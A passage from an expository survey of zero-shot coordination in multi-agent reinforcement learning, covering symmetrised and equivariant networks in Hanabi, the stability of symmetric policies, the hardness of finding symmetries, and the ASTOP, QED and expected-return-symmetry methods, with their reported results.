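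Two agents with the same policy may still play badly. In the left/right game, the symmetriser turns both "always left" and "always right" into a coin toss, which raises their cross-play score from −1 to 0 but lowers their self-play score from 1 to 0. Muglich and colleagues point out that if a network acts very differently under each relabelling, averaging over a large group produces nearly random play. Suppose a Hanabi agent has learned to play its first card after a red hint, its second after a blue hint, and so on through the five colours. If the symmetriser averages these choices over all five rotations of the colours, the agent plays each card with probability 1/5 after any hint.

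The Hanabi agents' networks in the 2022 experiments estimate the value of each action, so the symmetriser averages these values instead of probabilities. If a network follows one rule for four colours and makes an exception for the fifth, averaging can make the agent follow the common rule for all five, which may be one way symmetrising improves play.

Symmetrising does not break ties between different equivariant policies. In the two-stage lever game, "repeat" and "switch" are both already equivariant, so the symmetriser leaves them unchanged and they still average −0.5 when paired. Muglich and colleagues argue that two designers who use their method with the full symmetry group are in the best possible meta-equilibrium, but they derive this from the 2020 claim about other-play, so their argument has the same gap.

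### Averaging the memory

Most agents for partially observable tasks have recurrent networks, which store a summary of the past in a memory and update it at each step. If the symmetriser runs the network on |G| relabelled observations, it produces |G| updated memories. Muglich and colleagues average them and use the result as the shared memory for the next step:

hₜ = (1/|G|) Σ hₜ,g,

where hₜ,g is the memory that the network produces from the observation relabelled by g. They do the same for the second set of memory values in their type of network.

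This average is the same whichever relabelled version of an observation the agent sees, so the policy remains equivariant over a whole episode. But this also means the memory cannot record which colour an earlier observation contained. An agent that had to remember for several steps whether it had seen left or right would fail. This probably matters less in Hanabi, because every observation usually lists what past hints revealed about each card. Keeping a separate memory for each relabelling would preserve the information, but would require storing |G| memories.

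Muglich and colleagues compared averaging with a simpler scheme that keeps only the memory from the original, unrelabelled observation. Averaging tended to do slightly better. For one type of agent, it scored 13.62 in cross-play and the simpler scheme scored 13.32, a difference well within the margin of error. The simpler scheme also doesn't guarantee equivariance over a whole episode, because its memory depends on the labels of earlier observations.

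### Two uses and their cost

The most direct approach would be to train the symmetrised network itself, but this requires running the network |G| times for every decision in training. Muglich and colleagues propose two uses that need less computation.

- A designer can train an ordinary network on randomly relabelled examples, as in other-play but with relabellings drawn only from G. The designer then symmetrises the network over the whole of G after training.
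- A designer can take a network that someone has already trained by any self-play method and symmetrise it.

Both uses still require |G| runs per decision when the agent plays. A computer can do these runs in parallel, but the number grows quickly. Five interchangeable colours have 120 reorderings, and ten have 3,628,800. According to *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a one-shot game in which N players have m₁, …, m_N actions can have up to N! × m₁! × … × m_N! symmetries. For two players with ten actions each, the maximum is about 26 trillion.

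In one-shot games, designers can avoid the sum because a joint strategy respects the symmetries exactly when interchangeable actions have equal probabilities. The lever game has 362,880 symmetries but only two kinds of lever, so each symmetric strategy can be described by the probability of pulling the odd one. This shortcut helps little in Hanabi, where the best action depends on a long history that also contains colours.

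Muglich and colleagues therefore use a subgroup, a smaller group within the full symmetry group, and treat the choice of subgroup as a setting to adjust. This also lets a designer use the symmetries they know when they cannot list them all. (In 2025, Muglich and colleagues turned to symmetries learned from trained policies.)

For Hanabi they chose two subgroups, which are easiest to picture with the five colours at the corners of a pentagon. The cyclic group C₅ contains the pentagon's five rotations, and the dihedral group D₁₀ adds its five reflections.

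The rotations can map any colour to any other, so they work as well as all 120 reorderings for a rule that involves only one colour, but not for every rule that relates two. A C₅-equivariant agent could still respond differently to a hint of the colour one step clockwise from the last card played. A D₁₀-equivariant agent must treat the two neighbouring colours alike, but may distinguish them from the two colours further away. If two policies differ by a colour relabelling chosen at random from all 120, symmetrising over C₅ is certain to make them identical only when the relabelling is one of the five in C₅. This has probability 1/24, compared with 1/12 for D₁₀.

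Choosing a subgroup also involves an arbitrary convention. There are six groups of each kind, depending on how the colours are placed around the pentagon, and parties who name the colours differently may choose different ones. Muglich and colleagues fixed one group of each kind for their experiments.

### Results in Hanabi

To test training on a subgroup, Muglich and colleagues trained ten agents with relabellings from C₅ and ten with relabellings from D₁₀, then symmetrised each agent over the subgroup it had trained with. They compared these agents with the 12 other-play agents from 2020 that had no auxiliary task. Each pair played 5,000 games, and a team that lost all its lives scored zero.

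| Agents | Number of agents | Cross-play score | Standard error | Games lost by running out of lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play, all 120 relabellings | 12 | 15.32 | 0.65 | 30.8% |
| Trained and symmetrised with C₅ | 10 | 15.45 | 0.47 | 24.3% |
| Trained and symmetrised with D₁₀ | 10 | 16.08 | 0.42 | 19.7% |

All three groups averaged about 24 points in self-play. The D₁₀ agents lost fewer games than the other-play agents but scored less in the games they didn't lose, averaging about 20.0 points against 22.1 (inferred from the table). Their overall average was 0.76 points higher, about one standard error of the difference.

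This is weak evidence that the equivariant agents are better. The two sets of agents came from separate projects, and the 2020 agents had four different architectures while the new agents all had the same one. Muglich and colleagues warn that average cross-play scores can vary greatly with the seeds, the architecture, the batch size and even the number of training GPUs.

The second experiment is more convincing because it compares the same agents before and after symmetrising. It covers four training methods: the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), independent Q-learning (where each agent separately learns the value of its own actions), other-play, and the fifth level of off-belief learning.

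| Training method | Number of agents | Self-play before | Cross-play before | Cross-play with C₅ | Cross-play with D₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 12 | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.61 | 3.61 |
| Independent Q-learning | 10 | 23.15 | 10.53 | 13.57 | 13.62 |
| Other-play | 12 | 23.93 | 15.32 | 16.07 | 16.48 |
| Off-belief learning | 5 | 24.20 | 23.77 | 23.77 | 23.89 |

The gains from D₁₀ range from 0.12 points for off-belief learning to 3.09 for independent Q-learning. The p-values for these gains were about 0.09 for off-belief learning and below 0.0003 for the other three methods. The tests may overstate the evidence if they treated the scores of different pairs as independent, since each agent appears in many pairs.

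The five rotations provided most of the benefit in three of the four cases, and adding the reflections helped only slightly. This would make sense if symmetrising mostly removed habits that involved one colour at a time. For example, one agent trained by independent Q-learning hinted the fourth colour to tell its partner to discard its first card. Its responses to the five colours became more consistent after symmetrising.

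The other-play agents also improved, although they had trained on all 120 relabellings. Since the symmetriser leaves an equivariant policy unchanged, Muglich and colleagues conclude that other-play had not made these agents fully equivariant. That is plausible, but averaging ten estimates of an action's value may also cancel some of the network's errors, and averaging the memory changes the network too. The experiment did not separate these effects. The agents improved by losing fewer games, 24.6% instead of 30.8%. Their average score in the remaining games stayed at about 22.

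Most of the gap between self-play and cross-play remains after symmetrising. Other-play agents had scored 8.6 points less with unfamiliar partners than with their training partners, and symmetrising over D₁₀ recovered 1.2 of those points. The auxiliary task in the 2020 experiments had helped other-play far more, adding almost 7 points. For SAD agents, symmetrising recovered only about 1 point of a 21-point gap. Some of the remaining failures may involve symmetries outside D₁₀, but symmetrising over all 120 colour relabellings would still not resolve disagreements about conventions that treat every colour alike.

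### Whether a symmetric policy is stable

A policy that respects the symmetries often earns less than an arbitrary convention would if everyone followed it. Even so, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) prove in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* that, under certain conditions, a designer cannot gain by retraining one agent without the symmetry restriction.

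The theorem applies to games in which all players receive the same payoff and some players are interchangeable. A symmetric strategy profile gives interchangeable players the same strategy. It is locally optimal if no small change that keeps it symmetric would raise the payoff. The theorem is that every locally optimal symmetric profile is a Nash equilibrium, so no player can raise the payoff by changing strategy alone, however large the change.

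The proof starts with a profile in which one player could raise the payoff by switching to some action. Suppose that player and every player interchangeable with them each switch to that action with a tiny probability p. The chance that exactly one switches is roughly proportional to p, while the chance that two or more switch is roughly proportional to p². If p is small enough, the gain from a single switch outweighs any loss from several switching at once. This small symmetric change would raise the payoff, so the original profile was not locally optimal.

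Emmons and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two identical taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they choose the same group. The best symmetric strategy is for each taxi to toss a coin, which gives an average payoff of 1.5. If one taxi tosses a coin, the average is 1.5 whatever the other does, so neither can gain by changing its strategy alone.

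But the taxis can gain by changing together. If one goes to work with probability 0.6, the other gets 1.6 by going home and 1.4 by going to work, so it has a reason to specialise. Emmons and colleagues prove that, except in games with certain kinds of ties, a locally optimal symmetric profile withstands small joint changes only if it is deterministic. In the lever game, two agents that both pull the odd lever have no reason to switch. If they choose at random among the other nine, a slight preference for lever 4 in one agent makes lever 4 the better choice for the other.

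To see how common this instability is, they generated random games with two to five players and two to five actions, 100 for each combination. In 36% to 60% of the games, depending on the combination, the best symmetric profile they found involved randomising and was therefore unstable. They then changed the payoffs in these unstable games by tiny amounts that differed between players, and let all the players switch to their own best responses at the same time. The players lost between 56% and 90% of the expected payoff on average. Agents that each keep learning on their own after deployment could run into this problem.

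The 2022 theorem covers symmetries that exchange players, but colour symmetries in Hanabi relabel actions. Emmons and colleagues conjectured that the theorem extends to relabelled actions, and Tewolde and colleagues later showed that it does. Tewolde and colleagues also found that requiring a solution to respect symmetries can make a good one harder to compute. In a one-shot game with a shared payoff, a program can find the best unrestricted joint strategy by reading the payoff table once. But finding an equilibrium that respects a given set of symmetries is in general as hard as the problems that gradient descent solves, for which no fast general algorithm is known.

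The theorem provides a weaker assurance for trained networks, because it concerns probabilities over complete plans for a game, while training adjusts a network's weights. Designers also usually cannot check whether training has reached a local optimum. Even the equilibrium may be poor, as when agents in the lever game settle on choosing at random among the nine equal levers.

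## The problem of unknown symmetries and the first methods for finding them

Other-play and the equivariant networks of 2022 both need a designer to supply the symmetries, or at least a subgroup of them. The rules of a card game usually make its symmetries obvious, but a robot's surroundings seldom do. In *Symmetry Agnostic Learning for Multi-Robot Zero-Shot Coordination*, Strawn and Ayanian argued that this makes other-play difficult to apply in robotics. The user must understand the task well enough to write its symmetries into the program, and may waste time looking for symmetries that do not exist or that the robots will never encounter. Muglich and colleagues raised the same objection in 2025 against symmetry-based methods in general, including their own equivariant networks. They added that separately trained agents can be incompatible even in a task without symmetries.

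### Other-play without the right symmetries

Two robots from different firms might work in the same kitchen, carrying dishes around a central island. They block each other unless both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise. If the left half of the room mirrors the right half, the reflection is a symmetry that swaps the two directions. Given this reflection, other-play would favour a safer strategy, such as waiting until the partner has passed.

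But the firms may have no model of the kitchen. Their robots receive camera images and rewards, but nobody has written down the rules T, U and R, so the firms can't check whether the reflection preserves them. A cautious firm might include only the identity among its symmetries. Muglich and colleagues point out that other-play then becomes self-play, because relabelling the partner's policy by the identity changes nothing and J_OP(π) = J(π). Allowing every rearrangement of the set of policies, to prepare for every conceivable partner, also fails, because most of the resulting partners play badly and the firm's agent learns only the best response to a random player.

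Other-play can use a large group of symmetries without a full list of them, provided the designer can describe their pattern. If the kitchen has 12 identical plates and 8 identical pans, they can be relabelled in about 19 trillion ways, but other-play needs only one random relabelling per agent in each episode, which a program can produce by shuffling the plates and the pans. Tewolde and colleagues note that every finite group also has a small set of generators, which are members that produce all the others in combination. Swapping two colours and rotating all five are enough to generate the 120 reorderings of Hanabi's colours. If the designer cannot describe the pattern, other-play trains only with the symmetries the designer happened to notice, and agents remain free to break the rest.

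Symmetries may also hold only approximately. Suppose a worn patch of floor makes the clockwise route 1% slower. The reflection is no longer an exact symmetry, so a designer who follows the definition must exclude it, which again leaves only self-play. A real training run may still settle on either direction, because a 1% advantage can easily be too small to outweigh random variation early in training, although a perfect learner would always choose the faster one.

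Tewolde and colleagues discuss a similar case in a one-shot game. Two players earn 10 if both choose red, 11.9, 12 or 12.1 if both choose the same one of three other colours, and nothing if their choices differ. No two colours are symmetric, but players who cannot reliably tell the three better colours apart would average only about 4 by choosing among them. They should therefore choose red, just as players in the ten-lever game should choose the odd lever. Tewolde and colleagues cite the economist Eric van Damme's argument that even the slightest uncertainty about the payoffs may be enough reason to choose red. Other-play would find red if the designer treated the other three colours as interchangeable. It is unclear how large a difference a designer can safely ignore, and they leave a general treatment of approximate symmetries to future work.

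The most serious case is a task with no symmetries. Suppose the kitchen has a sink on the left and a refrigerator on the right, so that no reflection preserves it, but walking clockwise and walking anticlockwise still earn the same reward. Separate runs can settle on different directions, just as before. A method that only finds environment symmetries would not help, because even a complete and correct list would contain only the identity.

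Muglich and colleagues used IPPO to train five self-play agents in a simple layout of Overcooked V2, a cooking game designed to test zero-shot coordination. The agents averaged 162 points with their training partners but fewer than 7 with one another, although we cannot tell from the scores alone whether broken symmetries or other conventions caused the drop.

### How hard the symmetries are to compute

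A designer who has a complete model can use a program to search it for symmetries. The program cannot try every relabelling, because even 20 states have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ reorderings. Treutlein and colleagues note that Kang and Kim's 2012 results imply that finding the symmetries of a Dec-POMDP is graph isomorphism-complete. This means that a program can translate either problem into the other in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A fast algorithm for either problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for the other.

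When Tewolde and colleagues wrote in 2025, nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for graph isomorphism. The fastest known algorithm, by László Babai, is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. Most researchers also believed that the problem was not NP-hard, meaning it was easier than the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, call the search for Dec-POMDP symmetries NP-hard, but the completeness result does not support this stronger claim.

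Tewolde and colleagues prove that the difficulty arises even in one-shot games for two players with a shared payoff, which are Dec-POMDPs with a single step. Any network can be turned into such a game by giving both players one action for each node and making their payoff depend only on whether they choose the same node, two connected nodes or two unconnected nodes. A relabelling of the actions then preserves the payoffs exactly when it preserves the connections, so finding the symmetries of the game is at least as hard as finding those of the network.

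Some cases are easier. A program can quickly find symmetries that exchange players without renumbering their actions, as well as duplicate actions, which give the same payoffs whatever the other players do. If each player has only a few actions, the program can find all the symmetries in polynomial time, however many players there are. The problem becomes difficult when several players have many actions.

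Narayanamurthy and Ravindran (2008), in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes*, had earlier proved the corresponding result for tasks with one agent who sees the whole state. Their proof also provides a practical method:

1. Draw the task as a network in which each state is a node and each arrow between two states carries the probabilities and rewards of the actions that lead from one to the other.
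2. Sort the numbers on each arrow, so that the names of the actions no longer matter.
3. Give the network to a standard graph isomorphism solver, which returns the relabellings of the states.
4. Work out which relabellings of the actions go with them.

They tried this on grids where an agent walks to one of two opposite corners. Merging equivalent cells made the task quicker to solve. Finding the symmetries took almost half the time saved, but a computer could still solve grids twice as large in the same time.

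Their second test was a simplified game of soccer on a grid, with an attacker who chooses moves and a defender who moves at random. The solver found that the game was not symmetric about the pitch's centre line, although it looks symmetric. Whenever the attacker runs into the defender, the game returns to a fixed starting position, and reflecting the pitch changes that position. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran had to change this rule to make the game symmetric. The solver also found symmetries they had not thought of. Next to the northern wall, for example, moving north has the same effect as standing still. This symmetry exchanges two actions only in some states, so other-play, whose relabellings apply in every state, could not use it. The test still shows that writing down symmetries by intuition can mislead, since intuition produced a false one here and missed several true ones.

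Theoretical hardness may not be the main obstacle, because it concerns the worst case and ordinary tasks are often easier. *Exploiting Symmetries in POMDPs for Point-Based Algorithms* reports experiments in which a program quickly found the symmetries of partially observable, single-agent tasks, because the networks for these tasks had few connections.

The size of the input is a bigger obstacle. These results assume an explicit table of the task, and "polynomial" means polynomial in the size of that table. For a Dec-POMDP, the table needs an entry for every combination of state, joint action and next state, and more for the observations and rewards. The solver could not handle even the small soccer game on an 11 × 10 grid, which has 11,990 states. Hanabi's deck alone has about 10⁵⁶ distinguishable orders. People can see Hanabi's colour symmetry because they read a page of rules instead of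 a table, but Tewolde and colleagues warn that even the easy cases may become hard again when a program works from a shorter description of a game. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran suggest finding symmetries in a small version of a task and hoping that they carry over to the full one. That would work for Hanabi's colours, but it still requires a model of the small version.

### ASTOP: grouping joint actions by reward

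Strawn and Ayanian avoid the table by inferring symmetries from the rewards agents receive in training. Their method, Automatic Symmetry Tracking Other-Play (ASTOP, 2022), was meant for robots that share a task such as fighting a wildfire. In their location-selection game, each robot chooses a place to fly to without communicating. The team's reward is the average value of the chosen places minus the average cost of reaching them, but it is zero if two robots choose the same place.

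Each training step runs as follows.

1. The current policy proposes a joint action, which assigns a place to every robot.
2. The program stores the joint action with all the others that have earned the same reward. It treats such a set as an equivalence class.
3. It draws a second joint action from the same class.
4. It mixes the two at random, taking each robot's choice from one or the other.
5. The robots carry out the mixture, and the program uses the resulting reward to update its estimate for the whole class.

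In one example, two robots earn 1.0 if the first goes to place 3 and the second to place 5, or the other way round. Mixing these two joint actions sends both robots to the same place half the time, so the estimate for the class falls towards 0.5. If another class keeps a higher value after mixing, the robots learn to prefer it.

Strawn and Ayanian tested this example with two robots and four places. Self-play robots scored 1.0 in training but less than 0.6 with separately trained partners. ASTOP scored 0.8 in both settings, matching other-play, which had been given symmetries worked out by hand. With three robots and six places, self-play fell from 1.0 in training to below 0.3 with separately trained partners, while ASTOP stayed above 0.7. They did not work out the symmetries by hand for more than two robots, so the larger tests do not include other-play.

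They then generated 1,200 random graphs for each of several team sizes. The table gives the average rewards.

| Robots | Places | Self-play | ASTOP | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.847 | 0.906 | 0.512 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.667 | 0.902 | 0.637 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.676 | 0.915 | 0.490 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.654 | 0.934 | 0.440 |

ASTOP's advantage over self-play grew from 0.06 with two robots to 0.28 with five, probably because a larger team has more ways to disagree.

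Finally, they loaded the policies onto small quadrotors, which flew to marked places in a laboratory. Two self-play quadrotors averaged 0.52, two ASTOP quadrotors 0.84, and a mixed pair 0.92. The mixed pair probably did best because the ASTOP quadrotor avoids places its partner might want, which leaves the self-play quadrotor free to take a valuable one. With three quadrotors, a team that used only self-play averaged 0.44 and one that used only ASTOP averaged 0.76. The flights show that the policies run on real machines, but the coordination problem is the same as in simulation, where each robot must choose a place without knowing what the others will choose.

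ASTOP puts conventions that earn equal reward in the same class even if no symmetry connects them, and this can be useful. In the kitchen with the sink, it would mix the clockwise and anticlockwise conventions, find that the robots block each other and look for something safer. Other-play would not do this, because the two conventions are not symmetric. But the rewards must be exactly equal. If one route were 1% slower, the two conventions would be in separate classes and ASTOP would never mix them.

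ASTOP can also overrate a large class because it mixes only two joint actions at a time. Suppose matching on any of nine levers gives a reward of 1, and matching on a tenth gives 0.4. Mixing two of the nine matching pairs produces a match half the time, so the class appears to be worth about 0.5 and ASTOP prefers it to the tenth lever. Separately trained agents would then average only 0.11, whereas other-play, given the symmetries, would choose the tenth lever.

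The method does not extend naturally to Hanabi. It stores whole sequences of joint actions, and because Hanabi's deck is shuffled, the same sequence almost never recurs in the same circumstances. Hanabi also has only 26 possible scores, so a single class would contain a huge number of unrelated games. Mixing moves from two such games would often produce illegal or senseless ones, whereas in the location game every robot can reach every place. Strawn and Ayanian acknowledge that their approach may be inefficient with many actions and leave the search for equivalence classes in larger action spaces to future work.

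### Quasi-equivalence discovery: comparing trained policies

A year before ASTOP, Bullard and colleagues had tried to find symmetries using a different source of information, the policies that self-play produces. If one run ends with a convention and another with a relabelled version of it, a program that finds the relabelling has found a symmetry that matters for coordination, without having to look for those that don't.

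Bullard and colleagues studied emergent communication, in which agents develop their own signals. A sender sees one of several goals and chooses a message, and a receiver sees the message and guesses the goal. If messages take no energy and all goals are equally common, nothing connects any message with any goal, and separately trained agents can only guess. Bullard and colleagues therefore made some messages take more energy than others, as when a robot signals by moving, and made some goals more common than others. They used a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common goal comes up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The best code matches the most common goal with the message that takes the least energy, and continues in that order. Separate parties can each arrive at this code, provided that no two messages take the same amount of energy.

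Their algorithm, quasi-equivalence discovery or QED, deals with messages that do cost the same.

1. Begin with a list that contains only the identity.
2. Train a set of joint policies by other-play with the current list. In the first round, this amounts to self-play.
3. For each pair of policies, look for a relabelling of observations and actions that makes the second behave like the first. The program adjusts the relabelling to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.
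4. If the remaining divergence is small enough, add the relabelling to the list.
5. Stop when the policies score about as well in cross-play as in self-play. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the longer list.

Bullard and colleagues tested QED on two tasks with five goals. One had ten messages, each with a different cost. The other had 17 messages, with one cheapest message and four groups of four messages that had the same cost within each group. These messages can be reordered within their groups in 24⁴ = 331,776 ways. The table gives the average success over ten pairs of agents. Always guessing the most common goal would succeed 44% of the time.

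| Method | All costs different: self-play | All costs different: cross-play | Some costs equal: self-play | Some costs equal: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Self-play, best 10% of runs | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Other-play, symmetries given | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| QED | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

When all the costs differed, self-play failed only because many runs ended with a poor code, and keeping the best runs fixed this. But when some costs were equal, even the best runs disagreed. Their score of 0.57 is close to the 0.58 expected if they agreed on the lowest-cost message and had a one-in-four chance of agreeing on each of the others (0.44 + 0.56 × ¼ = 0.58). QED matched other-play without receiving the symmetries.

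Both features of the task were necessary. With free messages or equally common goals, QED's cross-play success fell to between 0.20 and 0.27. This reflects a limit of those tasks more than a fault in the algorithm, because they give separate parties nothing on which to base a code. (With free messages and unequal goals, the agents could have reached 0.44 by always guessing the most common goal. But their training rewarded realistic probabilities, so they guessed each goal about as often as it occurred.)

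QED needs no model of the task, but it needs near-optimal policies. Bullard and colleagues kept only the best 10% of runs, and they warn that poor policies can lead QED to learn false equivalences. A slightly worse policy earns slightly less reward in self-play, whereas a false equivalence on the list affects every policy trained afterwards. QED also relies on different runs arriving at different versions of the same convention. If every run broke a symmetry in the same way, QED would stop without finding it.

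QED only works on small tasks because it represents each relabelling with one matrix that has a row and a column for every possible observation, and another that has a row and a column for every action. This is easy with five goals and 17 messages but impossible in Hanabi, which has far too many possible observations. QED also needs a new set of near-optimal policies each round, and these would take a long time to train for Hanabi. Even with enough computing power, QED might not find a relabelling that closely matches an agent that signals with colours to one that signals with ranks, and the gap between self-play and cross-play would remain.

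In 2025, Muglich and colleagues again looked for symmetries in trained policies, but they replaced the observation matrix with a neural network and judged each relabelling by the return of the relabelled policies.

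## Expected return symmetries in 2025: learning symmetries from trained policies

In the kitchen with a sink on one side, no environment symmetry connects the clockwise and anticlockwise routes, so other-play cannot relabel one as the other. At the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, Muglich and colleagues presented expected return symmetries, a wider class of relabellings that can connect such conventions. These must turn the best policies into other best policies, but they need not preserve the task's dynamics or rewards. An agent can learn them from play, without a model of the task or a list of its symmetries, and then use them in other-play.

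### What other-play needs from its relabellings

Other-play prepares an agent for relabelled versions of its own policy, so its success depends on which relabellings the designer includes. Muglich and colleagues argue that the group of relabellings should connect policies diverse enough to represent the partners an agent may meet. These policies should also all be good, because a sensible partner would not follow a poor policy, and preparing for one needlessly lowers reward.

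A version of the cat-and-dog game shows why both properties matter. Alice sees the animal and has four options. She can turn a light on, which earns 0.01 points, or leave it off, which earns nothing. She can also remove a barrier, which loses 5 points but lets Bob see the animal too, or bail out, which ends the game with 1 point. Bob earns 10 points for correctly guessing "cat" and 11 for correctly guessing "dog", and loses 10 for a wrong guess. He can also bail out for 0.5. The codes "on means dog" and "on means cat" both earn 10.505 points on average.

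This game has no environment symmetry except the identity. Swapping the two light signals changes which one earns 0.01, and swapping the animals changes which guess earns 11. The table compares three sets of relabellings that other-play could use.

| Relabellings | What Alice learns | Average with her training partner | Average with a separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity only | Signal with the light | 10.5 | 0.26 |
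| Identity and the swap of the light signals | Remove the barrier | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Every rearrangement of the set of policies | Bail out | 1 | 1 |

The identity alone provides no diversity, and the score of 0.26 assumes that half the runs learn each code. Allowing every rearrangement gives the most diversity, but it prepares Alice for a nearly random Bob. Swapping the light signals connects the two good codes and leaves out the poor policies.

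When a group connects only good policies, the highest other-play value is an upper limit on the average cross-play score. The two are equal only if the group connects all the policies that other-play might learn. For example, "repeat" and "switch" are not connected in the two-stage lever game, so agents that have an expected return of 0.5 in training average 0 in cross-play when half the runs learn each policy.

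The two properties are not enough on their own. For any task, a designer could pick one optimal policy and use all the rearrangements that leave it unchanged. Other-play would always find that policy, so separately trained agents would coordinate perfectly. But this would amount to agreeing on a policy for that task in advance, so Muglich and colleagues require a general rule that produces a group of rearrangements for any task.

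### Relabellings that preserve the return

A relabelling can preserve returns without preserving the task, as in the following coordination game. Two agents each choose action 1 or action 2. If both choose 2, they receive 1 point immediately. If both choose 1, they move to another state, where they receive 1 point on the next step whatever they do. If their choices differ, they receive nothing.

| Joint choice | Reward now | Reward on the next step | Return without discounting |
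|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both choose 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Different actions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping the two actions turns "both choose 1" into "both choose 2", which has the same return. The swap is still not an environment symmetry, because it changes both the next state and the immediate reward. Self-play can learn either joint policy, and two agents that learned different actions score 0 together.

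The formal definition applies this test to policies that explore. Let Q(τ, a) be the return an agent can expect if it takes action a after history τ and everyone then follows the joint policy π. A Boltzmann policy chooses actions with probability

π(a | τ) = exp(Q(τ, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(τ, b)/α),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The temperature α determines how often the agent tries actions that look worse. A low temperature makes it choose the best action almost always, while a high one makes its choices nearly random.

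A relabelling φ is an expected return symmetry if it turns each of the highest-return joint policies of this form into another of them. The rerouted game with α = 0.25 has two such policies. In one, both agents choose action 1 with probability 0.98, and in the other they choose action 2 with probability 0.98. Both return about 0.96, and the swap exchanges them. Tossing a coin also satisfies the formula, but it is excluded because it returns only 0.5.

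Expected return symmetries form a group. Applying two in turn still maps optimal policies to optimal policies. There are finitely many relabellings, so repeating any one enough times gives the identity, which means each has an inverse. The group contains every environment symmetry, because environment symmetries preserve Q-values as well as the return.

Muglich and colleagues need exploratory policies because a relabelling can lower the return in situations that the best policies never reach. In the cat-and-dog game, an agent that always signals with the light would earn just as much with "remove the barrier" and "bail out" swapped. Occasional random actions do not help, because they choose both options equally often, so the swap still leaves the return unchanged. Given this false symmetry, other-play would value removing the barrier and bailing out equally, at 3.25 points each, and Alice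 would have no reason to prefer removing the barrier.

A Boltzmann policy tries better alternatives more often than worse ones. At a temperature of 1, Alice removes the barrier about 55 times as often as she bails out after seeing a cat, so the swap lowers her return. The temperature must still be high enough for the loss to show up in sampled games. Muglich and colleagues report a temperature of 0.375 for this game. If they applied it as in the formula above, Alice would remove the barrier about once in 600,000 games, and the false swap would lower the average return by less than 0.00001 points.

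Two conventions with equal returns can still be distinguishable. In the rerouted game, designers could agree to prefer the earlier reward, and their agents would then always earn 1. Other-play with the swap gives every joint policy a value of 0.5, because it treats the delay as an arbitrary label. Preferring early rewards is a tie-breaking rule, with the drawbacks that Treutlein and colleagues found in such rules, but training may favour early rewards without any agreement between designers. Expected return symmetries therefore help when separate training runs would settle on different conventions, but they halve the agents' reward when the runs would have agreed anyway.

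Under a strict reading, the definition is also sensitive to small differences in return. If the delayed point were worth 0.99, only "both choose 2" would belong to the set of best policies, and the swap would no longer qualify. The learning method, however, looks for relabellings that lose little return, so it could also connect the two routes through a kitchen where one is 1% slower.

### Learning the relabellings

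Each party first trains a pool of self-play policies with different seeds. It then trains a relabelling while keeping the policies fixed. Since these policies are already close to optimal, a relabelling that keeps their return high is approximately an expected return symmetry.

1. The program picks two actions to swap, such as "hint red" and "hint blue" in Hanabi.
2. It places a small neural network between the environment and a policy from the pool. The network changes each observation before the policy receives it, and the program swaps the two actions whenever the policy chooses one of them.
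3. The relabelled agents play many episodes with one another. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the observation network to raise their return, averaged over the pool.
4. The program repeats this with other pairs of actions and keeps the relabellings that preserve the return best.
5. The party trains new policies by other-play with the relabellings it has kept, and deploys the one with the highest return.

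In the red and blue example, the network can keep the return high by swapping red and blue throughout the observation. If the program swapped the hints but not the observations, the agents would misread each other. The method does not need to relabel states because policies depend only on observations and actions.

Relabellings learned one at a time need not form a group, so Muglich and colleagues run a second round of training in Hanabi that encourages them to behave like members of one. In 65% of cases, the program applies the new relabelling between two that it learned earlier, and rewards the new one if the combination still leads to good play. It also penalises the new relabelling if applying it twice does not restore the original observation, because swapping the same two actions twice changes nothing.

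Two-player Hanabi has 20 actions, so there are 190 ways to relabel them by swapping two. Muglich and colleagues applied the same swap to both players, because allowing different swaps would have given 36,100 combinations. They tried 64 swaps chosen at random and kept the best 11. The table shows how these 11 performed with six policies from outside the pool. The pool's own policies averaged 24.04 before relabelling.

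| Measure | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Score after one relabelling | 22.88 | 23.32 |
| Score after two in turn | 21.10 | 22.16 |
| Score after three in turn | 20.36 | 20.94 |
| Error after applying the same relabelling twice | 31.4% | 16.7% |

The second round helped, but even one relabelling loses about 0.7 points, and the losses build up when several are combined. The relabellings only approximate a group. Forkel and colleagues also point out that the method is not guaranteed to find all the environment symmetries.

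Most of the 11 relabellings were probably not colour symmetries. Only 10 of the 190 action swaps exchange two colour hints, so a random sample of 64 contains three or four of them on average. The relabellings that are not colour symmetries must swap actions that the rules of Hanabi treat differently.

The search takes a lot of compute. Each of the 64 second-round runs in Hanabi used 2.25 billion steps of play, or 144 billion steps in total for each party, not counting the first round or the training of the policies themselves.

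Muglich and colleagues also propose a version that does not fix the action swap in advance. It takes two policies π and ρ from the pool and searches for a relabelling φ that maximises XP(π, φ(ρ)), the score of π when paired with the relabelled ρ. If π and ρ are relabelled versions of each other, the best φ raises this score to the self-play level. Bullard and colleagues' QED similarly compares pairs of policies, but it looks for similar behaviour rather than a high joint score.

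The cross-play version can learn more general changes to the actions, but it requires the pool to contain at least one pair of policies that a relabelling can connect. A flexible network might also turn ρ into a useful partner for π without preserving ρ's convention, and the objective does not measure how well φ(ρ) plays with itself.

### Results in two small games

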